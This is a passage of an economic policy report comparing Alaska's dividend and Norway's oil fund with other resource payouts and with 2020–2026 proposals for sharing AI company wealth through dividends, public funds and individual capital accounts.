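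Residents had good reason to defend both the fund and their checks, but once the fund's income began to pay for schools and troopers, they could defend the fund without defending the dividend. That income also became a substitute for taxes. Gary Stevens, the Senate president, argued in 2026 that Alaskans already receive a second dividend, because without the fund they would have to pay an income or sales tax. Almost everyone receives the dividend, but it has to compete with low taxes and public services, which almost everyone also values.

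Cutting the dividend and introducing a tax affect different people. Berman and Reamey (2017), in *Effect of Alaska Fiscal Options On Children and Families*, compared a cut in the dividend from $2,000 to $1,000 with seven possible tax increases. For every $100 million raised, the cut would cost families with children in the poorest quarter of the population $120 per person, while a graduated income tax would cost them $11. Childless households as a whole would lose slightly less from the dividend cut ($115 per person) than from the income tax ($124).

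By their estimates, a flat income tax of 2 percent would have raised roughly half as much as the cut, so matching it would have taken a tax of about 4 percent. Ignoring the effects on federal tax, a family of four would lose $4,000 from the dividend cut, and would pay more than that under the 4 percent tax only if its taxable income exceeded $100,000. For a single adult, the threshold would be $25,000. Many working adults without children would therefore lose less from a smaller dividend than from the tax, as would higher-income families. Poorer families receive much of their dividend income through their children, who cannot vote.

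I think this explains more than any lack of public support does. Cutting equal payments takes the same number of dollars from everyone, but the alternatives cost some people more than others. If income from AI companies paid for both a dividend and the services that wage taxes now support, politicians would face the same choice.

### Effects on work

Because nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, researchers cannot easily compare Alaskans who receive it with Alaskans who don't. Jones and Marinescu instead built a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Minnesota, chosen because together they resembled Alaska in 1977–81. From 1982 to 2014, the share of people aged 16 and over with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska than in the synthetic one. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the exercise with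 other states and starting years. About 94 percent of the 1,836 comparisons produced a larger difference.

This estimate is too imprecise to prove that a basic income would not reduce work, though people often cite it as proof. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3.0-point fall in employment to a 3.3-point rise. The behavior of Swedish lottery winners suggests that a payment of this size would by itself reduce employment by about 1.7 points, well within the interval. The study therefore makes a large fall unlikely but cannot rule out a modest one.

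Jones and Marinescu think the dividend may have had two opposing effects on employment. Some people work less when they have other income, but recipients also spend the money locally, which creates jobs. Using estimates from other research, they calculate that the extra spending would raise employment by about 1 point, leaving a net fall of 0.7 points. *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, 2025) looked at what happened shortly after payments of different sizes. It also found signs that employers wanted more workers while some people wanted to work less.

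The share of Alaskans working part-time did rise, to 1.8 percentage points above the share in the comparison states, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.2. The rise was largest among married women, at 3.5 points. Some of them probably moved from full-time jobs and others may not have been working before, but the two groups cannot be separated in the data.

The comparison uses only five years of data from before the dividend began, when Alaska was adjusting to the end of pipeline construction. The state had also just abolished its income tax, which could have encouraged people to work and hidden some of the dividend's effect. Estimates from alternative versions of the comparison ranged from almost no change in employment to an increase of about 2.8 points, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that employment did not fall sharply.

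The effect of a payment large enough to live on is much less clear. In 2009 the dividend was $1,305, or about 3 percent of average income per person. A couple's combined dividends came to about a seventh of the federal poverty guideline for two people in Alaska, so few people could have given up work and lived on the dividend.

A larger payment might also attract people from other states. Goldsmith noted that if workers moved to Alaska for the dividend, wages would fall and employers would gain part of the benefit. He knew of no evidence that this had happened, and by 2026 legislators were worried that people had been leaving the state for a decade.

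### Effects on poverty

The best evidence on how the dividend affects poverty comes from *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024), which uses census and survey records since 1990 to estimate how many Alaskans would have been poor without it. The economist Matthew Berman first corrected the data because official statistics miss much of the money paid to children. He found that the dividend reduced the number of people below the poverty line by 20 to 40 percent, depending on the year. Outside 2020, up to 15 percent of children would have been in poor families without the dividend, compared with 10 percent with it. Among Indigenous people in rural areas, where paid jobs are scarce, it lowered the poverty rate from 28 percent to under 22 percent.

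Berman and Reamey estimated that the 2015 dividend of $2,072 lifted about 25,000 people out of poverty (described in Saport, 2017, *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska*).

These calculations simply subtract the dividend from people's incomes. They do not account for people who would have worked more without it, jobs created by recipients' spending, or what the state might have done for poor families with the same money. The dividend reduced inequality only slightly, lowering the Gini coefficient by 0.02 on a scale from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 1 (one person has all the income). Equal payments can lift many people over the poverty line without taking much from the rich or greatly changing their share of income.

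Berman found that the dividend's effect on poverty had weakened since 2000 as inflation reduced its value. In 2015 a family of four received $8,288, about a third of the official poverty line for a family of that size. In 2025 such a family received $4,000, about an eighth.

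## Norway's oil fund and other public payouts from resources, 1969–2026

Norway's parliament, the Storting, uses oil income to help fund the state budget, so residents receive it as hospital care, schools, pensions and lower taxes. They do not get an oil dividend, although people often name Norway alongside Alaska as a place that pays one. The oil fund was worth about $2.3 trillion in October 2026, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). That is roughly $410,000 for each of about 5.6 million residents, more than three times as much per person as Alaska's fund.

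Governor Hammond thought Alaskans would protect their fund only if each of them got a check from it. Norway's fund has never sent citizens checks, and it has survived every change of government since 1990.

### How the state collects the money

Oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary company tax of 22 percent and a special tax of 71.8 percent. They subtract the first tax from their profit before calculating the second, so the combined rate is 78 percent. On a profit of 100 kroner, a company pays 22 in company tax and then 71.8 percent of the remaining 78, which is 56.

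A rate that high need not stop companies from investing, because the state also bears most of the cost of what they build. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, companies have been able since 2022 to deduct an investment from the special tax in the year they make it, and they deduct it from the company tax over six years. Suppose a company spends 100 million kroner on a field that later earns 150 million. Its deductions save it 78 million in tax, so it invests only 22 million of its own money. It then pays 117 million in tax on the income and keeps 33 million, a 50 percent return. That is the same return the project made before tax (ignoring the delay in some deductions), so a project worth doing without the tax remains worthwhile.

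Companies could try to avoid the tax by selling oil cheaply to a sister company abroad. To prevent this, a public board sets "norm prices" for oil, which companies must use to calculate their taxable income, whatever price they charged.

The combined tax rate on oil company profits has been 78 percent since 1992, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Norway upstream fiscal summary*, but the Storting has been more willing to change the deductions. In June 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand for oil, it temporarily let companies deduct 124 percent of what they invested from the income subject to the special tax.

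Since 1985 the state has also held direct stakes in many oil and gas fields, paying its share of the costs and receiving the same share of the income. A state company, Petoro, manages these stakes. The state also owns 67 percent of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, which it founded as Statoil in 1972. The Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* puts that year's petroleum taxes at 303 billion kroner and other petroleum revenue, mostly from ownership, at 255 billion. With taxes alone, Norway would therefore collect little more than half as much.

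### Why the fund invests only abroad

Companies found Norway's first big oil field, Ekofisk, in 1969 and began production in 1971. For two decades, governments spent the revenue as it came in. In 1983 a committee of experts proposed putting it in a fund and spending only the real (after-inflation) return (Centre for Public Impact). The Storting, Norway's parliament, passed a law creating the fund in 1990, a few years after a collapse in oil prices had shown how risky it was to depend on them. The law was meant to give the government some room if oil prices fell, and to help it deal with an aging population and the eventual decline of oil (*The history*, by Norges Bank Investment Management, or NBIM, the part of the central bank that runs the fund).

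The fund stayed empty for six years because the government used the oil money to cover a deficit in the rest of the budget. The finance ministry made the first deposit, of just under 2 billion kroner, in 1996.

From the beginning, the fund has had to invest outside Norway. If the state had spent or invested all its oil revenue at home, wages and prices would have risen, the krone would have strengthened, and Norwegian exporters of fish, metals and machinery would have struggled to compete. Investing in foreign shares and bonds keeps most of the money out of the domestic economy until the government brings some of it back.

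The state now puts all its net petroleum income into the fund each year, and the Storting withdraws enough to cover the gap between the budget's other revenue and its spending. The plan for 2026 was to put in 521 billion kroner and take out 452 billion. Interest and dividends on the fund's investments were expected to bring in another 461 billion, slightly more than the withdrawal.

By the end of 2025, the fund had received 5,420 billion kroner from petroleum, net of withdrawals and costs, and had earned 13,457 billion on its investments (Norwegian Petroleum's *Management of revenues*). Most of what Norway has saved therefore came from the profits, rents and interest of companies and governments abroad, rather than directly from oil.

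### How much the rule lets the government spend

In 2001 the Storting adopted a rule that, over time, governments should spend no more than the fund's expected real return, which it estimated at 4 percent of the fund's value a year. In 2017 the government lowered the figure to 3 percent because it expected investments to earn less. If a fund earns 3 percent a year after inflation and the state spends 4 percent without making new deposits, the fund loses more than a quarter of its real value in 30 years.

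Norway's oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026).

| | Whole country | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | 22,014 billion kroner | 3.9 million kroner (about $410,000) |
| Three percent of it | 660 billion kroner | 117,000 kroner (about $12,000) |
| Proposed spending for 2027 | 608 billion kroner | 108,000 kroner (about $11,000) |

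Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports the proposed spending as 2.7 percent of the fund. The finance ministry aims below 3 percent in normal years because it expects to spend more in recessions. It estimates that spending 2.7 percent in normal years will bring the average to 3 percent.

Spending as measured under the rule can differ a good deal from what the Storting withdraws. The rule uses a "structural" measure, which removes the effects of booms, slumps and one-time events. For 2026 this measure was 579 billion kroner, while the planned withdrawal was 452 billion. Most of the difference came from a change in how employers hand over tax withheld from wages, which brought some of the previous year's tax into 2026. Without the adjustment, the government could have treated the extra revenue as permanent income.

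In Norway's 2026 budget, oil money, as measured under the fiscal rule, paid for 26.8 percent of state spending, up from 21.5 percent in 2024. Taxes on the rest of the economy still covered about 72 percent. Alaska's budget depends much more on its fund.

The largest item in the Norwegian budget is National Insurance, which covers pensions, disability, sickness and parental leave. Vigsnæs and Oppen (2024), in *Er det dette skattepengane mine går til?*, updated for the 2027 budget, calculate that it accounts for about 35 percent of state spending, and pensions alone for about 17 percent. Norwegians have a legal right to these benefits. No law reserves the oil fund for pensions or gives any pensioner a claim on it, although its official name since 2006 has been the Government Pension Fund Global. The fund still makes it easier for the state to pay pensions. By the ministry's estimate, it was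 worth 20,500 billion kroner at the start of 2026, while the old-age pension rights that Norwegians had already earned had a present value of about 11,500 billion.

Parties bargain every autumn over relatively small additions to the budget. In the deal of 25 November 2026, they raised the use of oil money by 7.4 billion kroner, or 0.03 percent of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026)). They also gave hospitals another billion kroner, set the price of a monthly public transport pass at 499 kroner in every county, and promised that the state would cover three quarters of necessary dental costs for people over 75.

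### Why the arrangement has lasted

Norway had a working democracy and an effective tax office long before it had oil. It combined its pensions and other benefits into National Insurance in 1967, and by 1970 it was collecting about a third of GDP in taxes. Voters already knew what they wanted the state to pay for, and officials were used to accounting for large sums. In countries that had oil before they had such institutions, rulers could often live on oil revenue instead of taxes.

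Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik tested a version of this explanation in 2006 by comparing growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. Natural resource exports were associated with slower growth where institutions were weak, but not where they were strong. Only 15 of the countries had institutions good enough to cancel the harm. The study did not examine resource funds, and countries with good institutions differ from others in many ways. Still, the results suggest that Norway's method would be hard to copy without similarly strong institutions.

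The parties also agreed on the rule, except for the right-wing Progress Party, which opposed it in 2001 and campaigned for years to spend more. In 2013 the party joined the government, and its leader, Siv Jensen, became finance minister. She proposed record spending of oil money in 2016, but The Nordic Page's *New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway* (2016) notes that governments rarely used more than 3 percent of the fund, although they could use 4. A year later her government lowered the limit to 3 percent, which required no cuts because actual spending was already around that level.

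The rule is a convention, not a law, and the Storting could withdraw any amount by a simple majority. Governments exceeded the limit for several years after 2001, partly because falling share prices had made the fund smaller than expected, and again in the financial crisis of 2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Each time they later came back below it. The rule allows this because the limit applies to an average over time, and governments are supposed to adjust gradually to large changes in the fund.

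This flexibility probably helped the rule survive, but so did luck. Norway used 2.7 percent of the fund in both 2016 and 2026, yet the amount doubled after inflation, from 290 to 579 billion kroner (Vigsnæs and Tjoflot, 2026, *Oljefondet veks i rekordfart*). A limit is much easier to keep when it rises every year, and Norwegian politicians have never had to apply the rule through a long decline in the fund's value.

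In *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The country that became too rich"), a 2025 bestseller, the economist Martin Bech Holte argues that the fund has made the state wasteful and weakened people's reasons to work. Vigsnæs and Oppen point out that sick leave is high and costly. But the finance ministry expects unemployment of only 2.1 percent in 2027. That low rate doesn't rule out an effect on work, because it excludes people who have left the labor force.

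### What a fall in AI shares would cost

The fund's five largest shareholdings are all in technology companies: Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Shares made up 72 percent of the fund in mid-2026 (NBIM's *The investments*). Norwegians therefore already own part of the income from AI, and the state budget depends on how much that part is worth.

In a hypothetical scenario tested in 2025, the fund's managers estimated that a severe fall in AI shares, spreading to the rest of the market, could reduce the fund's value by about 35 percent. A fall of that size from the fund's September 2026 value would be a loss of about 7,700 billion kroner, leaving 14,300 billion. The 3 percent limit on spending from the fund would then be 429 billion kroner, about 180 billion less than the amount planned for 2027. To close the gap, Norway would have to cut its budget by around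 8 percent or raise taxes on the non-oil economy by more than a tenth.

The government would not have to cut services as soon as the fund lost value. The fund lost 23 percent on its investments in 2008 and earned most of it back the next year, so cutting services in between would have been unnecessary. But Jens Stoltenberg, who was prime minister when Norway adopted the rule and is now finance minister, has warned that share prices could take many years to recover after a crisis like the one of 1973 (MojaNorwegia). The finance ministry also says that a lasting fall would hurt the budget more than it once would have, because the fund now pays for a much larger share of it.

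Even ordinary movements in the fund's value are large compared with the budget. In the third quarter of 2026, the value fell by 670 billion kroner, more than a year's planned spending. Investment losses accounted for well under half of the fall. Most of the rest came from a stronger krone, which lowers the value of foreign shares in kroner without changing what they could buy abroad.

The fund's AI shares offer some protection against the loss of wage taxes. If AI replaced many workers and its owners prospered, wage taxes would shrink but the fund would grow. AI shares would be most likely to collapse if AI proved less profitable than investors expect, and in that case more people would probably keep their jobs and keep paying wage taxes. This protection works only if the profits go to companies whose shares the fund can buy.

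### Four other schemes

Most governments that have paid out resource money have had neither Norway's institutions nor its savings. The four schemes below differ in almost every other respect, so they are useful for contrast but poor evidence of the effect of any single feature.

| Scheme | Where the money comes from | What people get | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, from 2010 | Higher prices for fuel and power at home | 455,000 rials a month per person | Inflation had destroyed more than nine tenths of its value by 2022 |
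| Mongolia, 2010–12 | Mining revenue, some of it borrowed in advance | Up to 21,000 tugrik a month per person | Ended after two and a half years |
| New Mexico, from 2025 | State funds built up from oil and gas, plus the ordinary budget | Free child care at any income | Too recent to judge |
| Marshall Islands, from 2025 | A trust fund financed by the United States | About $200 every three months per person | Too recent to judge |

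Iran had long given its people a share of its oil by selling them fuel far below the world price. This helped rich families most, since they had cars and large houses. In December 2010 the government raised fuel prices steeply, quadrupling the price of rationed petrol, and compensated nearly everyone with the same monthly payment of about $45. The payment was more than a quarter of the median household's income per person, many times the share that Alaska's dividend makes up of a typical Alaskan's income.

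Poverty and inequality in Iran fell at first. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) found no general decline in work, though some people in their twenties may have worked less. This is better evidence about larger payments than Alaska's experience, although many Iranians were poor enough to need wages as well.

Iran fixed the payment in rials. The payment cost more than the higher prices brought in, which added to the government's deficit, and sanctions then cut oil exports and sent inflation above 30 percent. No government had abolished the payment or raised it, and by the spring of 2022 its 455,000 rials were worth about $1.50 at the market exchange rate. When the government then ended another subsidy, it introduced larger payments that excluded the richest tenth of the population.

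Mongolia's payments began as election promises. In 2008 one of the two main parties offered every citizen 1 million tugrik from the country's new mines, and the other offered 1.5 million. They governed together afterward and set up a Human Development Fund in 2009. The fund paid each citizen 120,000 tugrik in 2010 and then 21,000 tugrik (about $17) a month from 2011. At that rate the payments cost around 5 percent of GDP, but the largest mine had hardly begun to produce, so the government borrowed against future mining income. It stopped the universal payments soon after the election of June 2012 and went back to paying only for children. Mineral prices fell, and by 2017 Mongolia needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

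Mongolia also tried something close to universal basic capital. From 2011 it gave citizens shares, eventually 1,072 each, in a state company that owns one of the world's largest coal deposits. The shares paid no dividend for most of the following decade, so they did little to help families that needed money.

New Mexico has put oil and gas income into permanent funds for over a century. In 2020 it created a trust fund for young children with about $300 million, and high oil revenue increased this to roughly $10 billion within five years. In 2022, about 70 percent of voters approved a state constitutional amendment that raised the yearly withdrawal from the largest permanent fund from 5 to 6.25 percent of its average value, with most of the increase going to early childhood programs. In November 2025 the state made child care free for families of all incomes, which it said would save them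 an average of $12,000 a year per child.

The amendment protects the extra withdrawal but does not guarantee free child care, so legislators could bring back fees if oil revenue fell. The program is generous, but parents who lost their jobs to AI would have less use for it than parents with jobs.

The Marshall Islands, a country of only around 40,000 people, made its first national payments in late November 2025. Every citizen living there can receive about $800 a year, roughly a tenth of GDP per person. The United States largely financed the trust fund behind the payments under agreements between the two countries. It tested nuclear weapons in the islands between 1946 and 1958 and still has a military base on one of the atolls, so the money is closer to compensation and rent for a strategic location than to income from a natural resource.

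### Which features went with durability

The schemes that lost their value or ended, in Iran and Mongolia, paid people out of current or expected revenue. Norway and Alaska built up investments first and limited withdrawals. With a fund, a drop in oil revenue does not immediately reduce payments, though money can still run short, as it did in Alaska in 2016.

Fixing payments in money terms was also a weakness, most of all in Iran. Norway's spending limit is a percentage of assets whose value tends to rise with prices, and Norwegian pensions rise under rules set in law. Alaska linked its formula to investment income, but its legislators stopped following it.

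Mongolian parties competed over how much to promise, while most Norwegian parties agreed on a spending limit and competed over how to use the money within it. It may also matter that Norwegians get services and pensions instead of a separate check. In Alaska, politicians could cut the dividend to pay for schools. Norway has no dividend to cut, so a party that wants more money for schools has to take it from something else or openly exceed the limit.

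These features appeared together in the few cases available, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The places that saved also had stable currencies, strong courts and experienced tax officials, and might have kept up almost any benefit they chose. New Mexico and the Marshall Islands will add some evidence, probably when oil or share prices next fall for several years.

Saving first also takes a long time. Norway made its first deposit 27 years after the discovery of Ekofisk. When Norway adopted the spending rule in 2001, the fund held about 386 billion kroner. Four percent of that would have given each Norwegian around 3,400 kroner a year, or less than $400.

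## Proposals to pay people from AI wealth, 2020–2026

Several recent proposals would avoid Norway's long wait by taking shares in AI companies that investors already value highly. Others would tax the companies or rely on their donations. The proposals range from a US Senate bill to a social media post, and none had become law by early December 2026.

On Trammell and Ho's scale of control over capital, philanthropy gives citizens the least, followed by UBI, state funds and UBC.

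### The Windfall Clause and the American Equity Fund

In a 2020 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "Windfall Clause", a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. Companies might agree because the promise would cost them little while such profits were still unlikely.

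In one illustration, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so a company with profits of $2.4 trillion would give away roughly $250 billion.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, proposed taxing large companies and land in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". According to GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, the essay considers what would happen if advanced AI pushed the price of many kinds of labor toward zero. Under his proposal, large companies would transfer shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value to an American Equity Fund every year, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. The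 fund would distribute the shares and cash to adult citizens. Altman estimated that within a decade each would receive about $13,500 a year.

Because Altman's tax recurs, the public would also acquire shares in companies founded after it began. Mills (2025) builds on the idea in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*. Under this plan, Congress would pass the tax in advance, but it would start only if an index of job disruption rose far enough.

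### Anthropic's promised shares

In October 2026, a month before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to the fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion in shares. If the company's value then rose by half, to $1.5 trillion, and the board added the 2 percent, the fund would hold 7 percent, or $105 billion, more than double its starting value.

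The fund might give to nonprofits or make "direct distributions to specific populations", and Anthropic mentions AI's effects on workers as one problem the fund could address. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported three days later that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges would together commit about 20 percent of its shares to public benefit.

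Beneficiaries would have no vote in any of this. Anthropic wholly owns the fund. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the company's seven directors. A separate trust elects the other four.

Paying out 5 percent of $50 billion each year would provide $2.5 billion, which could give 100,000 displaced workers $25,000 each or every US resident about $7. Philanthropy could support a whole population only if the owners of AI kept one another giving indefinitely, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

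### Cash from taxes

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests a UBI if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it, though he gives no tax rates or payment amount. To slow job losses before that point, he favors measures such as wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff.

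Anthropic published a policy framework with the essay. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different policies for different levels of unemployment:

- At around 5 percent, it proposes retraining grants, wage insurance and wider use of capital accounts.
- At 10 percent, its priority is expanded unemployment insurance.
- At unprecedented levels, it considers basic income, state funds and ways of sharing equity, and is less sure which would be right.

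A government that followed only the unemployment rate might never reach the third stage, because the rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. Anthropic advises governments to also watch labor force participation, wages and labor's share of income.

In May 2026, Kim Yong-beom, who has headed policy in South Korea's presidential office, suggested that the government use extra tax revenue from the AI boom to pay everyone an "AI dividend", according to 凤凰网's *美国左右两翼第一次握手，目标直指AI巨头的股权* (2026), a Chinese survey of plans for sharing AI wealth. This would need no new tax, but the money could disappear with the boom, as mineral revenue did in Mongolia.

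South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has said that the benefits of AI "must also go to the public" (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). He was speaking after a labor dispute at Samsung Electronics, where unionized workers had planned an 18-day strike. Those workers could press for more money because Samsung still needed them.

### Funds that own shares for the public

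OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund is one of several ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". AI companies would provide some of the initial money, and citizens would receive the returns directly, according to Brave New Coin. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports such a fund, arguing that wealth will increasingly go to those who "own the robots".

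The fund would invest in both AI companies and the wider economy, The Decoder reports. This mix would protect citizens if AI companies did badly, but give them a smaller share of the gains if those companies took over much of the economy. Tech Policy Press criticizes the fund's mechanisms as vague.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares. According to his press release of June 18, 2026, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would manage the shares and use their votes to block decisions that harmed the public. The president would nominate the members from names provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

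The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The separated companies could not own shares in each other or share directors.

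Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion implies that the taxed businesses are worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic make up only a small part of that, so most of the money would come from shareholders in much larger companies. Those shareholders include American retirement savers and Norway's oil fund. Sanders says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would owe nothing, but its shares would also lose value, which would shrink the dividend.

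Paying out 5 percent a year could also weaken public control. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise cash. If it sold 5 percent of its holdings each year, its stake in the companies would fall from half to about a quarter in 14 years.

The Center Square reports that critics warn the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them to move abroad. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who argues that a government cannot stay neutral toward companies it owns, taxes, investigates and buys from. Norway owns most of Equinor and still taxes it heavily, so ownership need not make a government lenient. But voters who received an AI dividend might well oppose safety rules that reduced it, much as Governor Hammond hoped Alaskans would guard their fund.

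DeHaven also points out that Alaska and Norway filled their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people. This is a moral claim to part of the value, whereas Alaska had legal title to Prudhoe Bay.

President Trump has shown interest in public shareholdings too. In June 2026 he spoke of AI companies "giving back something to the public" and predicted the public would become very rich. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that the administration already holds shares in Intel, US Steel and other companies. Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) puts this strategy at $27 billion. A 5 percent annual payout on that sum would give each US resident about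 $4.

Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies might welcome a public fund as protection against regulation and competition.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund, which is closer to what Alaska and Norway did. The fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets helped create private value. For example, companies such as Microsoft are being offered grid connections as late as 2033, so a company might give up some equity to connect sooner. The state would be selling something the company wanted, but a company that disliked the price could build its data center in another country.

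### Capital for each person

Under a 2025 law, the US Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The accounts can hold only index funds, and children generally cannot withdraw the money before they turn 18. Anthropic proposes opening such accounts to more people and letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies.

At 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would provide about $120. Like those in Britain's Child Trust Fund, the accounts belong to children, who cannot yet vote or spend the money.

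Within hours of Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk made the simpler offer of one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, for every American child, according to 凤凰网. Altman has become less certain about cash payments and now talks of "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a slice of a future AI model's computing capacity to use, sell or donate. He has not explained exactly what people would own. A slice's value would depend on what others would pay for it, so it might not provide a steady income.

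Governments could instead give people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted to. Trammell and Ho consider three reasons to give them capital directly. People might save too little because they are used to being able to earn a living. Broad ownership might keep a few rich owners from gaining too much political power. Large investors can buy assets, such as shares in private companies, that small investors often cannot. This last reason favors a state fund over individual accounts.

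To illustrate what full control would mean, Trammell and Ho imagine the extreme case of giving each citizen equipment with a device that could shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could then stop production much as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this could be very dangerous.

The table lists the main 2026 proposals from least to most individual control.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would receive | Status |
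|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benefit fund | Anthropic's shareholders | Not yet disclosed | Pledge, subject to stockholders' approval |
| Amodei's income support | AI companies or people with capital gains | Everyone, under a UBI | Proposal in an essay |
| South Korean AI dividend | Existing taxpayers, from extra revenue | Everyone | Suggestion in a social media post |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | AI companies, in part | Every American citizen | Company discussion paper |
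| Sanders's wealth fund | Shareholders in large AI companies | Everyone in America | Senate bill |
| Trump's public shareholdings | AI companies, on terms not yet set | "The public" | Remarks, though the government owns stakes in other companies |
| Byrne's dividend fund | Companies that benefit from public assets | The British public | One MP's proposal |
| AI shares in capital accounts | Not specified | Holders of the accounts | The children's accounts are law, but the right to hold AI stakes is only a proposal |

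### How much a $7 trillion fund would pay

A $7 trillion fund paying out 5 percent a year would distribute $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 for each of about 342 million US residents. That is almost the same as Alaska's dividend in 2025 and 2026, excluding the energy relief.

The average Social Security benefit for a retired worker was about $2,070 a month at the start of 2026, or $24,900 a year. The median full-time employee earned about $1,200 a week in 2025, or $62,400 a year. The fund needed to pay every resident either amount equals the annual payment times the number of residents, divided by the fund's annual payout rate.

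| Yearly payment to every resident | Total cost a year | Fund needed at a 5 percent payout | Fund needed at a 3 percent payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,020 (the Sanders fund) | $350 billion | $7 trillion | $12 trillion |
| $24,900 (average Social Security benefit) | $8.5 trillion | $170 trillion | $284 trillion |
| $62,400 (median full-time earnings) | $21.3 trillion | $427 trillion | $711 trillion |

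The 3 percent column uses Norway's more cautious spending rule.

To pay every American the average Social Security benefit, a fund that paid out 5 percent a year would need nearly as much wealth as all American households owned in late 2025, which was roughly $180 trillion after debts. Paying only adults would reduce the required fund by about a fifth. Sanders expects his proposed fund to pay for much more if AI companies keep growing quickly. To match the Social Security benefit, it would have to grow about 24-fold after inflation and payouts, which would take over 17 years at 20 percent a year and over 33 years at 10 percent.

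A $7 trillion fund could pay each person much more if it paid a smaller group. Its $350 billion a year could cover the average Social Security benefit for 14 million people, nearly twice the number of unemployed Americans in February 2026.

### Public support

In June 2026 the survey firm Verasight polled a nationally representative sample of 1,690 American adults. It asked whether the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, as Patrick Schena, who studies such funds, paraphrases the question in Fortune. Sixty-nine percent were in favor. Tilo reports that support was 64 percent when the question linked the policy to Sanders.

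These figures are high for such a radical measure, but only 30 percent of the same sample trusted the US government more than the leading AI developers to judge whether a model was safe. People may want a share of the companies without wanting politicians to run them. Support could fall if people heard that their retirement savings would lose AI shares, or if they had to choose between a dividend and lower taxes. Alaskans overwhelmingly supported their dividend in 1999, but legislators later cut it anyway.

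British polling shows similar distrust, though the pollsters did not ask about a public fund. Byrne cites a May 2026 survey by King's College London in which 65 percent of the public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Only 7 percent thought society would share them fairly.

### The case for jobs instead of cash

In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Gene Sperling, former chief economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues against spending AI revenue on equal payments of cash or capital. He thinks such plans treat people as if the economy no longer had a use for them. He wants to fund millions of "double dignity jobs", decently paid work that helps other people live with dignity. His example is care for the 8 to 16 million Americans with serious disabilities. There are only about 1.5 million trained support workers,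 and around 40 percent of them leave their jobs within a year.

He also objects to the cost, which he puts at about $3.6 trillion a year for Altman's American Equity Fund. He calculates that for roughly $1 trillion less than a UBI, the government could fund or subsidize 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, give working families with young children $10,000, pay $10,000 wage bonuses, and offer wage insurance or training support to 50 million people.

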